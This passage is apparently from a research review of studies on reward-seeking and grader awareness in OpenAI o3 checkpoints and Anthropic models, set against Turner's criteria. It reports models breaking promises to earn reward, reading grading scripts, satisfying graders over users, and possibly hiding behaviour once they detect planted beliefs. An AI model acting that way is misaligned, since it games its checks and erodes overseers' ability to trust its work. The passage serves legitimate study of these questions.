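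Suppressing the pattern changed how the model presented its work more than the work itself, and Anthropic saw no large increase in misconduct. The model showed little grader awareness when used internally outside training. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits and the reward both declined, but grader awareness fell only modestly. Other features of the prompts must therefore also encourage the habits. Anthropic ran the whole study on a different version of the model from the one it released.

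Højmark and colleagues say the findings in both system cards are evidence of grader awareness but do not directly measure reward-seeking. Anthropic weakened the model's idea of a grader but did not change what the model thought the grader wanted. A habit of advertising good conduct whenever an environment looks like training would also weaken if the model stopped recognizing training.

### What the documents might have changed

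The experiments with synthetic documents rely on the documents changing only the intended beliefs, which is not guaranteed. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to hack its reward without demonstrating it. This made the models hack more in some cases and less in others.

Højmark and colleagues tried to avoid such effects by writing about what authorities want rather than what AI models do. But the documents about honesty came closer to describing AI behavior, since they included situations in which an agent earns reward by secretly breaking a constraint. Training on them might teach a model that agents like itself do such things. The early checkpoint changed much less after training on the same documents, so any such side effect would have to have grown during o3's training.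 The researchers did not compare the models broadly on unrelated tasks before and after training on the documents.

The method is also better at finding reward-seeking than at ruling it out. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before getting reliable results, so a gap near zero in another model might only mean that the documents didn't work. More capable models might notice that someone had planted a belief and hide how they would otherwise behave.

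The evidence about growth comes from one training run, and nearly all the tasks were short programming exercises. The study of the open model Olmo 3 found no similar growth, so reinforcement learning may not always have this effect. The method also compares only the authorities that the researchers chose, so the grader might have had less influence than something they left out, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave.

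The experiments also do not distinguish terminal from instrumental reward-seeking, since the late o3 checkpoint could have broken its promise from either motive. Researchers could use the same method to make a model believe that its scores have no consequences for it, but the documents in these experiments covered only what the grader rewards.

### Comparison with Turner's criteria

The results meet some of the criteria that Turner published for admitting that reinforcement learning had produced a reward optimizer. The paper meets his requirement about the source because OpenAI, a major laboratory, co-wrote it. His condition about standard training also seems to hold for o3. The o3 checkpoints came from a real training run for a commercial model, nobody had told them to maximize reward or fine-tuned them on examples of doing so, and the synthetic documents only supplied beliefs. Whether the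 Redwood models meet this condition is more doubtful, because their training deliberately rewarded cheating.

The experiments do not meet Turner's condition that the model give up the task for reward, across varied tasks. The late checkpoint's rate of 87% in Broken Promises is above Turner's threshold of 70%, but a model that broke its promise got both the finished task and the reward it expected. In the experiments on code style, too, the model could finish the program whichever authority it followed.

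The model that answered 4 when the user wanted an odd number came closest to treating reward as its goal. But in the tests designed to elicit such behavior, o3 checkpoints chose their final action to satisfy the grader in at most 42% of transcripts.

There is also no evidence here that the models tried to influence the reward signal, which is Turner's third condition. In some tests, o3 checkpoints looked for the grading script and read it in up to a third of samples. Reading the script can help a model satisfy the grader, but it doesn't change the reward mechanism.

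This method has not tested Turner's second prediction, about reward optimizers that do not depend on text about AI. The documents refer to graders, users and developers, and Højmark and colleagues assume that the model already has concepts of all three.
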